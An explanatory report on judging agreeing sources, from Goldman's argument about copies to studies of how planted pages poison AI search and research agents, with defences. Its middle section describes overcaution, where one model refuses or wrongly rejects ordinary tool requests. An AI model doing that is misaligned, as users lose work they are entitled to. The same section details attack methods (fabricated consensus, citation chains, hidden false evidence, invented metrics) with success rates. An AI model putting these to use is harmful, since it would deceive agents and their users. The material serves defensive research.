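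Goldman gave the general argument for discounting copies in his 2001 paper on experts. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Write X for the guru's belief in a claim, Y for a follower's belief in it, and H for the claim being true. The likelihood ratio of the two beliefs together is

P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)

The first division gives the guru's own ratio. The second compares how often the follower agrees with the guru when the guru is right and when the guru is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so the second division gives 1 and the follower adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who repeats only 40% of the guru's claims, equally often whether the claims are true or false. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

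So an agent can't settle a dispute by counting pages. If ten sites copy one report with a likelihood ratio of 4, and two independent sources, each with the same ratio, contradict it, the evidence favours the two sources by 16 to 4. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often share influences. The assumption is even less safe for web pages, because they are so easy to copy.

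Goldman described two ways in which a second believer can add evidence. The second believer can reach the conclusion independently, for example by doing a separate experiment, or can start from the first believer's reasons and test them. In Barnett's example of the second way, Chad copies Beth's exam answer but checks it first, with a 50% chance of catching any mistake. He always agrees with Beth when she is right and half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If a newspaper checked the transport authority's figure this well and agreed with it, the probability of the congestion charge claim would rise from 50% to 67%. But if Chad is known never to change an answer, his agreement adds no evidence. An agent could therefore look for cases in which the newspaper rejected or corrected one of the authority's figures.

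David Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady who wrote about reductionism) argues in *When experts disagree* (2007) that Goldman's principle is false in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey by Alves and Posselt, explains that Goldman assumes learning about a follower leaves the hearer's estimate of the original expert unchanged. But a weather forecaster's followers may know her record. Even if they are poor forecasters themselves, they may be good judges of forecasters, and then their trust is evidence that she is good.

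Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for the view that people are warming the planet, their agreement would still be a reason to believe it, because they know the field well enough to tell which colleagues are competent.

The earlier example of the unfamiliar website, whose report had a ratio of about 1.7, shows how much such a follower can add. Half of these sites are good, reporting 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and half are worthless and report everything. Suppose a newspaper reprints the website's report without checking the claim. The newspaper has some idea of which sites are good, so it reprints 80% of what good sites report and 20% of what worthless ones do.

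probability of both reports if the claim is true = ½ × 0.90 × 0.80 + ½ × 1 × 0.20 = 0.46

probability of both reports if the claim is false = ½ × 0.10 × 0.80 + ½ × 1 × 0.20 = 0.14

likelihood ratio = 0.46 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 3.3

The newspaper has nearly doubled the ratio, to 3.3, without looking into the claim. This matches the ratio from a lookup with 80% accuracy, because the newspaper has in effect done that lookup. A second newspaper that judged the site separately would raise the ratio to 5.9, but more newspapers like this could never raise it above 9, the ratio for a site that is certainly good. Three independent good sites would have a combined ratio of 729.

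This newspaper also passes Goldman's test because, once the site has reported the claim, the newspaper reprints it 48% of the time if it is true and 25% of the time if it is false. So Coady's objection doesn't refute Goldman's formula, but fewer followers count as blind than his examples suggest.

According to Barnett, Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two kinds of dependence. Someone who depends autonomously on another person assesses that person's reliability and watches for reasons to doubt them. Lackey thinks agreement from someone who does this adds evidence. Someone who merely parrots, and would repeat anything, adds none, but Lackey attributes this to irrationality rather than dependence. She concludes that for peers, meaning people with equal evidence and ability, we don't need a principle that dependent opinions count for nothing.

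Barnett replies with a story about sexing chickens. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody can misapply either. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Nobody has copied anyone or been irrational, yet the chicken is equally likely to be male or female, because the millions are all reporting the result of the same test. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if someone could have predicted it with certainty from opinions already known, whether or not anyone copied.

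This definition is the most useful of the three for an agent, because much of the agreement it finds comes from shared data. The university department may have analysed the congestion charge without reading the transport authority's work, but used data from the authority's roadside monitors. Suppose those monitors show a fall 90% of the time when there has been one and 10% of the time when there hasn't. Then one faithful analysis of their data has a ratio of 9, and fifty such analyses together still have a ratio of 9. A satellite measurement of nitrogen dioxide could raise the ratio. Barnett's definition also covers an opinion that merely follows the majority of a group. An article that tallies studies the agent has already read adds no evidence, even if its author is very reliable.

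Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from a source that had reason to disagree. Suppose a motoring lobby would accept an authority's claim 30% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false, and would otherwise deny it. Acceptance is then 15 times as likely if the claim is true, which is enough to raise the claim's probability from 50% to 94%. A denial has a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.98 and would lower the probability from 50% to only 42%, because the lobby was likely to deny the claim whether or not it was true.

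Coady applies his argument to rumours too. According to Alexandra, he holds that rumours usually become more credible as they spread, because people drop the implausible ones. Alexandra agrees that this can happen in workplaces, where research has found rumours to be fairly accurate. Workers have a stake in the truth, some of them know the facts, and they remember who misled them. In other settings people pass on whatever suits their prejudices, as medieval Europeans did with false stories that Jews murdered Christian children. Websites that earn money from clicks have little in common with a workplace. The number of sites repeating a story is better evidence when those sites would lose something by being wrong.

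### Signs of a shared origin

Web pages often omit the source of a claim, so an agent has to infer it. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) treats this inference as the main task in separating true claims from false ones online, because a web where people are free to disagree will never be consistent.

Shared wording is the easiest sign of a common origin to check. Two articles that contain the same unusual phrase or identical quotation probably took at least that passage from the same source. This doesn't prove that nobody checked the information, since one of the reporters may have verified it before publishing.

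Dates can rule out some copying, because a page can't have copied one that didn't exist yet. If every article citing a figure appeared within a day after a press release, the press release is the likely origin. Websites sometimes change the date on a page when they update it, so an archived copy is better evidence than the date at the top.

An agent can also trace a figure's citations back to a document that cites no other source for it, such as a data file or a survey report. If three chains of citations end at the same document, the agent has one source for the figure, though it may have more than one opinion of that document if the people who cited it assessed it first.

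Shared ownership or funding is a less direct sign that sources depend on each other. The public relations firm behind minimumwage.com also created the Employment Policies Institute, so their agreement about the minimum wage was predictable. But a large company may own two newspapers with separate newsrooms that compete for stories. A common owner is a reason to raise the estimated chance of copying, especially if the owner has an interest in the claim.

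Shared errors are usually the strongest sign that agreeing sources are not independent. A teacher marking exams suspects copying when two pupils give the same strange wrong answer, but not when they give the same right answers. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, used this idea in an algorithm for truth discovery, the task of working out which of several conflicting values is correct. Their example has five sources that state where five computer scientists work.

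| Researcher | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
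| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Only source A is right about every researcher. D and E copied from C, and E added a mistake of its own. A majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong because C, D and E all repeat the same errors. A and B also agree on three researchers, but their shared answers are correct, and two careful sources would agree on correct answers without copying.

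The strength of the clue depends on three quantities: the error rate ε, the number *n* of wrong values a source might give, and the share *c* of its values that a copier copies. If two sources are independent and all wrong values are equally likely, they both give the true value with probability (1 − ε)² and the same wrong value with probability ε²/*n*. If one copies the other, the probabilities are

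same true value: *c*(1 − ε) + (1 − *c*)(1 − ε)²

same false value: *c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n*

Take an error rate of 20%, ten possible wrong values and a copier that copies 80% of the time.

| What the two sources give | If independent | If one copies the other | Ratio in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

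One false value shared by two sites is as much evidence of copying as about 20 shared true ones. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that one site copies another, and then finds ten values on which they agree. If all ten are true, the chance of copying rises to 41%. If nine are true and one is false, it rises to 96%.

Some shared errors are much weaker evidence of copying. If everyone who gets a fact wrong gives the same wrong answer, the ratio for a shared false value drops from 40 to about 4. Out-of-date facts are often like this, since two sites that both name last year's minister may each have failed to update. Dong and colleagues extended their method to allow for such common wrong answers. An agent should look for errors that two sources are unlikely to make independently, such as a misspelled surname or a figure with two digits swapped.

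Detecting copying requires knowing which values are false, which in turn requires detecting copying, so the method alternates between estimating the two. On the first pass, it puts the chance that A and B are dependent at 87%, and the chance for each pair among C, D and E at 99%. Discounting copied votes then gives the right values for DeWitt and Halevy. Those values show that C, D and E share errors and that A and B don't, so on the second pass the chance for A and B falls to 18%. The value for Carey is still wrong. To correct it, a fuller version also gives more weight to sources that have been more accurate so far, which favours A.

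The program has to account for possible copying from the beginning. If it started with a simple majority vote, C, D and E would outvote the others, and the program would treat their shared errors as true. An agent makes this mistake when it treats the majority view among its search results as true and then judges each source by whether it agrees with that view.

Dong and colleagues weight each value by the probability that the source supplied it independently. They don't discard a copier's values entirely, because copiers also add some of their own. In one of their examples, three sources agree, every pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, and a copier copies 80% of the time, so the three together count as 2.08 votes. The method can sometimes also show which source copied the other. A source that is accurate on the facts it shares with another and inaccurate on the rest is probably the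 copier.

The method reportedly improved accuracy significantly on both synthetic and real data. But it needs many facts from each source, and a research agent often has only one article from each. The agent can still compare incidental details in two articles, such as how they round a figure or spell an analyst's name.

### When a claim becomes its own source

In July 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, made up the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, and added it to the animal's Wikipedia article. Eric Randall recounted in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that British newspapers later used the name, and that the Wikipedia article then cited one of them as evidence for it. A reader who followed the citation would have found a national newspaper that appeared to confirm the article.

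Sourcing is circular when a newspaper repeats a claim from Wikipedia and Wikipedia then cites the newspaper as evidence for it. An agent that gave Wikipedia and the newspaper a likelihood ratio of 4 each would multiply them to get 16, even if both reports came from one invented phrase. Following citations backwards doesn't expose the loop if the newspaper doesn't name Wikipedia, because the chain seems to end at the newspaper. Dong and colleagues' method assumes that copying never runs in a circle, though they found that its results were not sensitive to such assumptions.

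Checking dates is the best defence against this kind of copying. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, so an agent can find when a sentence first appeared and look for an earlier source. For example, books on South American mammals published before the 2008 edit don't call the coati an aardvark. If a name or figure appears in no source before the edit that added it but in many afterwards, the agent should treat all the later pages as possible copies.

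Language models can create more of these loops. A model can write an article from existing web pages, and an agent can then find the article and count it as separate evidence from those pages. If the article doesn't list its sources, the agent can connect it to them only through shared wording and errors.

### How models respond to repetition

In *Whose Facts Win?*, published in January 2026, Jakob Schuster, Vagrant Gautam and Katja Markert tested how language models actually treat agreeing sources. They used 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

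The researchers started from 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. They made 7,440 pairs of tables. The two tables in a pair described the same thing but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers gave a model both tables, asked which detail was right, and recorded the probability of each answer, first with no sources and then with a source above each table. The change in probability measured the model's preference between the sources. The sources were also fictional, and each pair appeared in both orders because models' answers tend to be biased towards a particular position.

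All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. Eleven of them preferred government bodies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and the overall ranking put government first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

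The tables didn't show which detail was right, but most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers added that option. OLMo-2 32B gave it a probability of 0.2%. Some models did better, such as Qwen2.5 32B, which gave it 46%.

Next, the researchers set a government source against social media users, the weakest kind of source, and gave the weaker side more support in three ways.

| Support for the social media version | Average change in the models' preference | Side the models then favoured |
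|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 34 points | Social media |
| The same two users named above a single copy | 6 points | Government |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30 points | Social media |

In both of the first two rows, two people vouch for the detail, so the evidence is the same, but the models treated the rows very differently. In the third row only one person vouches for it, so the second copy should have had no effect, yet it moved the models almost as much as a second person did. They were responding to how often the text appeared rather than to how many people vouched for it. Even a table with no source mostly beat one with a named source once it appeared twice. People have a similar weakness, known as the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate if they have heard it before.

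The study can't show whether two social media users should outweigh a government body, because the facts were invented and no source had a track record. But the third row shows a mistake regardless of the sources' track records. That mistake also gives anyone who plants false pages a reason to plant several.

When models were told to work out which sources supported each answer, assess those sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition, they moved back towards their original ranking of sources. In most cases, the instructions weren't enough to restore that ranking. They reduced the effect of simple repetition more than the effect of a second user.

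Fine-tuning, or further training, worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to answer as the original would if each table appeared only once. They trained it on 1,500 conflicting pairs with newspapers and private individuals as sources. Then they tested it on government bodies and social media users, which it hadn't seen in training, and added an instruction to consider credibility.

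Before the training, repeating a table with no source against a government table shifted the model's preference by 45.9 points. After the training, the shift was 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government over no source. For repeated social media posts, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the model's preference for government over social media grew from 3.4 points to 9.1.

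The fine-tuning result comes from this one small model, and none of the 13 models could reason step by step before answering. Current research agents use much more capable models that usually do reason first, so they may detect that two passages are identical. They may be less likely to detect that two differently worded articles came from one press release, a case *Whose Facts Win?* didn't test.

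A designer can also merge pages with a shared origin before the model reads them, making one entry that lists every publisher's name. The table with two users' names above it was such an entry, and it kept the models from counting one text twice. But it also led them to give little weight to the second user, who might have been an independent source. The program should therefore merge pages only when it finds signs of a shared origin, not merely because they agree.

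## How do planted false pages mislead agents, and which defences help?

An agent can count pages that share wording or errors as one source, but that won't stop someone who writes each false page differently. A poisoned source is a page that an outsider has planted or altered to mislead readers, perhaps to sell a product or spread a political story. Genuine institutions can mislead agents too, but their pages aren't forgeries and need other remedies.

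*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of such attacks and found that none had tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product. False pages on the live web would mislead real people, so researchers usually insert them into an agent's search results in a closed test. Most of the success rates below come from these tests, and some assume that the search engine has already returned the planted page.

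### Attacks on the evidence

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built SearchGEO, a test with 44 questions about products and services in health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models answered every question once with real search results and six times with planted pages among the results. That gave 308 cases per model, 264 of them with planted pages. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

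| Attack | What the agent receives | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | Text that human visitors can't see, telling the agent what to recommend | 0.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | Text that human visitors can't see, written as fact | 2.4% |
| Misleading snippet | A search summary with a claim that the page itself doesn't make | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | One page that seems to come from an institution | 14.2% |
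| Fabricated consensus | Three pages of different kinds that agree and don't mention each other | 24.8% |
| Citation chain | An apparent authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

Hidden commands almost never worked, but hidden false evidence was more effective. With Gemini 3 Flash, it raised the success rate from 2.3% to 18.2%. Chen and colleagues point out that current safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse instructions, and false evidence doesn't contain any.

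The citation chain worked best, although it should be the easiest of the three-page attacks to discount. The review and the forum post openly cite their source, so by Goldman's test they add little unless their authors checked it. Many models apparently treated the references as confirmation. Forged authority used only one page, which may partly explain its lower success.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with an average of 13.4%. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the attacker's choice in two of its 264 attacked cases. Attacks succeeded more often against smaller models from the same companies, at 6.4% for GPT-5.4-nano and 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Chen and colleagues warn that users who pay less may get weaker protection without knowing it.

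The models that resisted best did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched only about 1.4 times per case, which suggests that it relied mostly on what it learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched nearly five times per case, but attacks still succeeded against it 9.1% of the time, so extra searching doesn't guarantee protection.

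A failed attack can still influence an answer. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it had moved towards the attacker's claim, and compared it with the same model's answer to the clean search results. In 15.0% of failed citation-chain attacks, the answer still moved by at least 0.3.

### When caution goes too far

An agent could avoid every planted recommendation by never recommending anything. Chen and colleagues found something close to this when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini on ten requests for OpenClaw skills. OpenClaw is a personal AI assistant, and skills are add-ons that an AI agent can install.

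With real search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a sound answer to all ten requests. Claude gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it wrongly rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of installing a skill for it. The researchers then added three planted pages that all described the same made-up skill. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the skill and gave the installation command all ten times, while Claude refused all ten times.

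GPT-5.4-mini's reliance on its training may explain why it did so well on the main test and so badly on this one. It could compare an unknown health brand with brands from its training, but that training probably covered few skills. The newer GPT-5.5 was no safer in a similar test across three families of skills, accepting the made-up skill in 16 of 18 cases.

Claude's caution depended partly on how risky the task was. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the skill only read information, for example summarising flight prices rather than booking a flight, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw. It still did not give a useful answer in three-quarters of these cases. In a small check, it rejected none of eight other developer tools.

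Someone who plants false pages may even benefit from an agent that is too cautious. If a search returns many invented brands, the agent may start to distrust the whole category, including the honest companies. A test of defences should therefore also include searches without planted pages, and count the good sources and real products that the agent rejects.

### One false paper in a long research run

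SearchGEO's agents gave fairly short answers. Zhu and colleagues tested longer research runs using MisKnow-Agent, which produces false documents matched to a research task. They ran 100 tasks on two open-source research programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. In these runs, one false document raised the share of reports endorsing a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%.

Before testing the agents, the researchers gave each document to five models with web search and asked whether its claims were real or misleading. They kept only the 5,933 documents that all five called misleading. Three of those models also ran the research agents, so the agents endorsed false conclusions from documents that their own models had called misleading when asked directly.

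An agent that has to read many pages and write a report faces a harder task than a model checking one document to answer one question. By the time the agent writes, it may have only a note of the claim. In some of WebThinker's runs, the researchers saw false evidence from an early search turn up again when the program wrote the report.

Every document in this collection was false, so the direct test didn't measure how often the models would call a true page misleading. If only a few pages are planted, an agent that asks its model about every page could discard more honest pages than planted ones, even with a modest rate of false alarms, as in the earlier example of flagged news sites.

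False evidence misled agents most when it arrived just before they wrote their reports. In these tests, which normally used three false documents, 40.5% of reports endorsed the false conclusion when the documents were available from the start, 44.2% when they arrived during the research, and 85.5% when they arrived just before writing. WebThinker was safer than the other program at the first two stages but slightly worse at the last. Its earlier advantage probably came from further research that displaced the false evidence, which there was no time for when the documents arrived just before writing.

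Zhu and colleagues also varied who seemed to have written the documents and what they looked like.

| Version of the false document | Six open-source combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
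| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open-source programs, looking like a paper mattered more than the institution's standing. The gap between papers and posts was 23.5 percentage points, compared with 14.8 between high and low authority. Anyone can copy a paper's layout, so it is poor evidence that a paper is real, though real papers may well deserve more weight than real posts. An agent could look for the paper on the website of the journal or institution that supposedly published it.

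Gemini Deep Research could still search the web, but the researchers had to supply the false documents as the user's own files. It may have trusted them more for that reason, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

### Edits to pages that anyone can change

If an agent already reads pages that the public can edit, an attacker can plant false claims there instead of building a convincing website. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, published in May 2026, Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov studied this with 176 questions on 11 topics on which people often ask other users for advice, such as antivirus software and restaurants.

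Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses that three open-source research agents retrieved led to user-generated content. The same pages also kept coming up for differently worded questions, so one altered page could affect many users. Two commercial products differed in how often they cited user-generated pages, which accounted for 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% in OpenAI's deep research. Either product may also have read pages it didn't cite.

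The researchers changed the text that the agents received from one such page, without touching the real page, so that it promoted something that doesn't exist. In one example, an agent recommended a fictitious Mexican restaurant in Austin. For an attack to succeed, the search had to return the page and the agent had to use what it said, so

share of reports affected = share of runs that retrieve the page × share of those runs that repeat the claim

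For the STORM agent, that rate was 0.762 × 0.486, or 37%. The other two agents had rates of 31% and 22%. Reports mentioned the invented thing only when the search had returned the altered page.

The subject mattered too. When the altered page came up, the agents recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of runs, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model might be harder to fool.

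This kind of attack has happened outside the laboratory. After an early version of the study came out, moderators of Reddit groups about medical supplements said that people were trying to manipulate AI answers through the groups' pages, and they changed how they moderate. The researchers then tested 460 supplement questions adapted from Reddit posts. In 10% of cases, an altered page led to a report that mentioned a nonexistent compound.

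Planted pages can influence how an agent plans its research as well as the evidence it uses. Luo and colleagues tested pages that introduced a made-up measure for comparing products, without giving the agent any instructions. Some agents adopted the measure, and the attacker's product became the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Ordinary promotional pages and prompt injection had almost no effect with the same budget. An agent should therefore check where its criteria came from, because a comparison can rely on an invented measure even when every fact in it is true.

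### Does a second false page make a difference?

The answer differs between studies.

| Test | What increased | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SearchGEO, fabricated consensus | One, two or three different sources | Success rose from 39% to 55% to 77% |
| SearchGEO, forged authority | One, two or three copies of the same source | Almost no change |
| MisKnow-Agent, open-source programs | One to five false documents | 54.7%, 59.5%, 61.0%, 60.3%, 58.3% |
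| MisKnow-Agent, Gemini Deep Research | One document, then three | Rose from 27% to 54%, then stayed between 50% and 56% |
| *Whose Facts Win?* | A second copy of one social media user's table | Preference moved by 30 points on average |

The SearchGEO rows come only from Gemini 3 Flash. That model sensibly gave extra weight to new sources but not to copies of an old one. However, the new sources only looked independent. As in the earlier example of reports that may share a press release, the second and third pages add little if there is a fair chance that one person wrote all three.

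MisKnow-Agent's open-source results may have levelled off because the first document had most of the effect. That document looked like a paper from a respected institution and matched the agent's task closely. Some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that don't exist, so honest pages may have contained little about them. In SearchGEO, the invented brand had to compete with real products in the other results, so additional support could make more difference.

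The results on exact copies probably differ for another reason. *Whose Facts Win?* measured shifts in probability in models that couldn't reason before answering, while SearchGEO counted only the final recommendations of a more recent model that could search again. A repeated text could shift a probability without changing the recommendation.

Nobody has tested these explanations by running all the versions on the same models. Meanwhile, a designer can't assume that one false page among many good ones is harmless, or that waiting for a second source will keep an agent safe.

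### Propaganda networks

Governments can plant far more pages than a company promoting a brand can. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, it had 150 domains and had published about 3.6 million articles. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated false stories from the network in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2%, and been inconclusive in the rest.

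NewsGuard saw this as a sign of "LLM grooming", in which propagandists fill the web with false stories so that language models will learn or retrieve them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They proposed that chatbots cite such sites mainly because of data voids, which are topics that reputable sources have covered very little.

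In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions in two locations, four times each, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Another count found that 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the site to support the false claim. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, and almost all were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered.

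This is good evidence that data voids matter, but weak evidence against deliberate seeding. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions. But someone who plants pages has most to gain where few other pages compete, so seeding could also produce the pattern the study found. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. Lawfare argues that some false stories spread into search results through many websites, while others are aimed directly at AI systems. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes earlier research that found hostile states may be targeting data voids.

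The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot cites. Odessa Journal describes a test with 300 questions in five languages, in which about 18% of answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin media. The share was slightly over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for manipulative ones. An agent writes its own searches, so it could rewrite a loaded question in neutral terms before searching.

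NPR and NewsGuard ran a test in July 2026 using 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story. Six chatbots answered all 30 questions, and NPR collected the first page of results from four search engines.

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers, or 7% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages, or 15%, under the different definition of failure described earlier. One of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, so the gap between chatbots and the engines most Western readers use may be smaller. The AI summaries at the top of the search results failed more often than the links below them.

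A chatbot can mislead without failing outright. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video imitating the magazine, a real case of forged authority. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR also found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

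Other results support the view that missing information is a large part of the problem. Abu-Fadel reports that in research by Morgan Wack and others, models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of stories that none had addressed. The language of the question can also matter. In NPR's English test, ChatGPT traced the supposed number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition to Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. When NewsGuard asked about a similar petition in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited the Russian outlet Sputnik to support the false claim.

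An agent can block known propaganda sites when it searches, but that doesn't remove what its model learned in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. These articles are a tiny part of the archive, which collects about two billion items a month, and developers may filter them out before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a model whose training data excluded the network's domains.

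Blocking a site doesn't remove its claims from other pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how Wikipedia articles came to cite the network. An agent that blocks the network can still pick up false claims from those articles.

### Warnings and reviews

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to be careful. Chen and colleagues instructed agents to scrutinise sources, compare them and watch for hidden commands. Zhu and colleagues told DeerFlow to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence supported it. They also tried having a second agent check each claim in the finished report and search for evidence.

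| Defence | Tested on | Attack success without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| Warning prompt | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% |
| Warning prompt | MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| Verification prompt | DeerFlow, three models | 60–76% | 37–57% |
| Review of the finished report | DeerFlow, three models | 60–76% | 20–58% |
| Prompt and review together | DeerFlow, three models | 60–76% | 15–62% |

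Every defence in the table helped, but none came close to solving the problem. With Intern-S1-Pro, the weakest of the three models in DeerFlow, combining both defences worked worse than using either one. With both, 62% of reports endorsed the false conclusion, compared with 57% for the prompt alone and 58% for the review alone. The reviewing agent searched the same collection of pages as the first agent, so it could find the false documents again and accept them. A reviewer might do better if it used a different search engine or had to find support outside the pages the first agent used, but Zhu and colleagues didn't try either.

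Models also tend to overrate their own answers after being misled. On SearchGEO's consumer technology questions, models rated the credibility of their own answers after a successful attack at an average of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. An outside model that saw only the question and the answer gave them 0.30. Developers who want a model to review reports should therefore consider using a different model from the one that wrote them.

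Defences can also have unexpected effects when a developer combines them with other software. Chen and colleagues ran three models inside OpenClaw with its default settings. Forged authority became less effective against DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7, but its success rate against Gemini 3 Flash rose by 31.8 percentage points. The researchers couldn't identify which part of the software caused this. Testing a model on its own may therefore be a poor guide to how a product that uses it will behave.

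### Filters and detectors

Blocking sites that host user-generated content stops attacks through those sites. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested how this affects reports by blocking eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, in an agent called Co-STORM. The average report had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9, and its quality score, which another model assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26.

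The score mostly reflects how well the agent writes, so it may barely change when a report loses a warning from someone who has used a product for years. The researchers themselves say blocking harms report quality. The harm probably varies by subject, since a report on vaccine doses needs Reddit less than one on cancelling a broadband contract. Blocking also does nothing about false pages on other sites.

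Another defence is to filter out text that seems unnatural. Some earlier attacks on search systems used garbled strings of words, which a detector can spot because they are hard for a language model to predict. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov compared 300 altered snippets with 300 ordinary ones and found that the altered text was easier to predict. A filter that removes odd-looking text would therefore tend to discard real people's posts before planted ones. Reversing the filter wouldn't help much, because the best of the three detectors, given one snippet of each kind, would pick out the altered one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

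Checking the finished report for anything unusual didn't work either. For all three agents, a poisoned report resembled the clean report on the same question more than clean reports on related questions resembled each other. The attack changed only a small part of the text, and the agent wrote that part in its usual style.

A model could instead read each page and judge whether someone is trying to manipulate the agent. The researchers estimated that checking every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, while checking only user-generated content would increase it by 7% to 11%. They didn't measure how many planted pages these checks would catch. Zhu and colleagues' direct test suggests that models can be good at spotting manipulation, but before relying on one, a developer would have to find out how many honest pages it rejects.

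None of these filters is designed to catch an invented standard of comparison. Luo and colleagues found that prompt-injection detectors failed against it, as did a method that keeps an agent's searches close to the original question. Telling the agent to verify things made the attack less successful, but also made the reports clearly less useful. Their own defence, provenance tagging, tracks where material came from. It preserved the reports' quality, but an attacker could get round it by using several sites.

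### Answering from each page separately

If an agent reads ten pages together, one persuasive falsehood can affect how it interprets the other nine. Some defences prevent this by keeping the pages apart. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes an early example, RobustRAG, which works in two steps:

1. The model answers the question from each page on its own.
2. A program combines the separate answers, for example by keeping the keywords that enough of them share.

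If an agent produces a separate answer from each page, a planted page can corrupt only its own answer. This makes it possible to prove that a limited number of planted pages can't change a correct result, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

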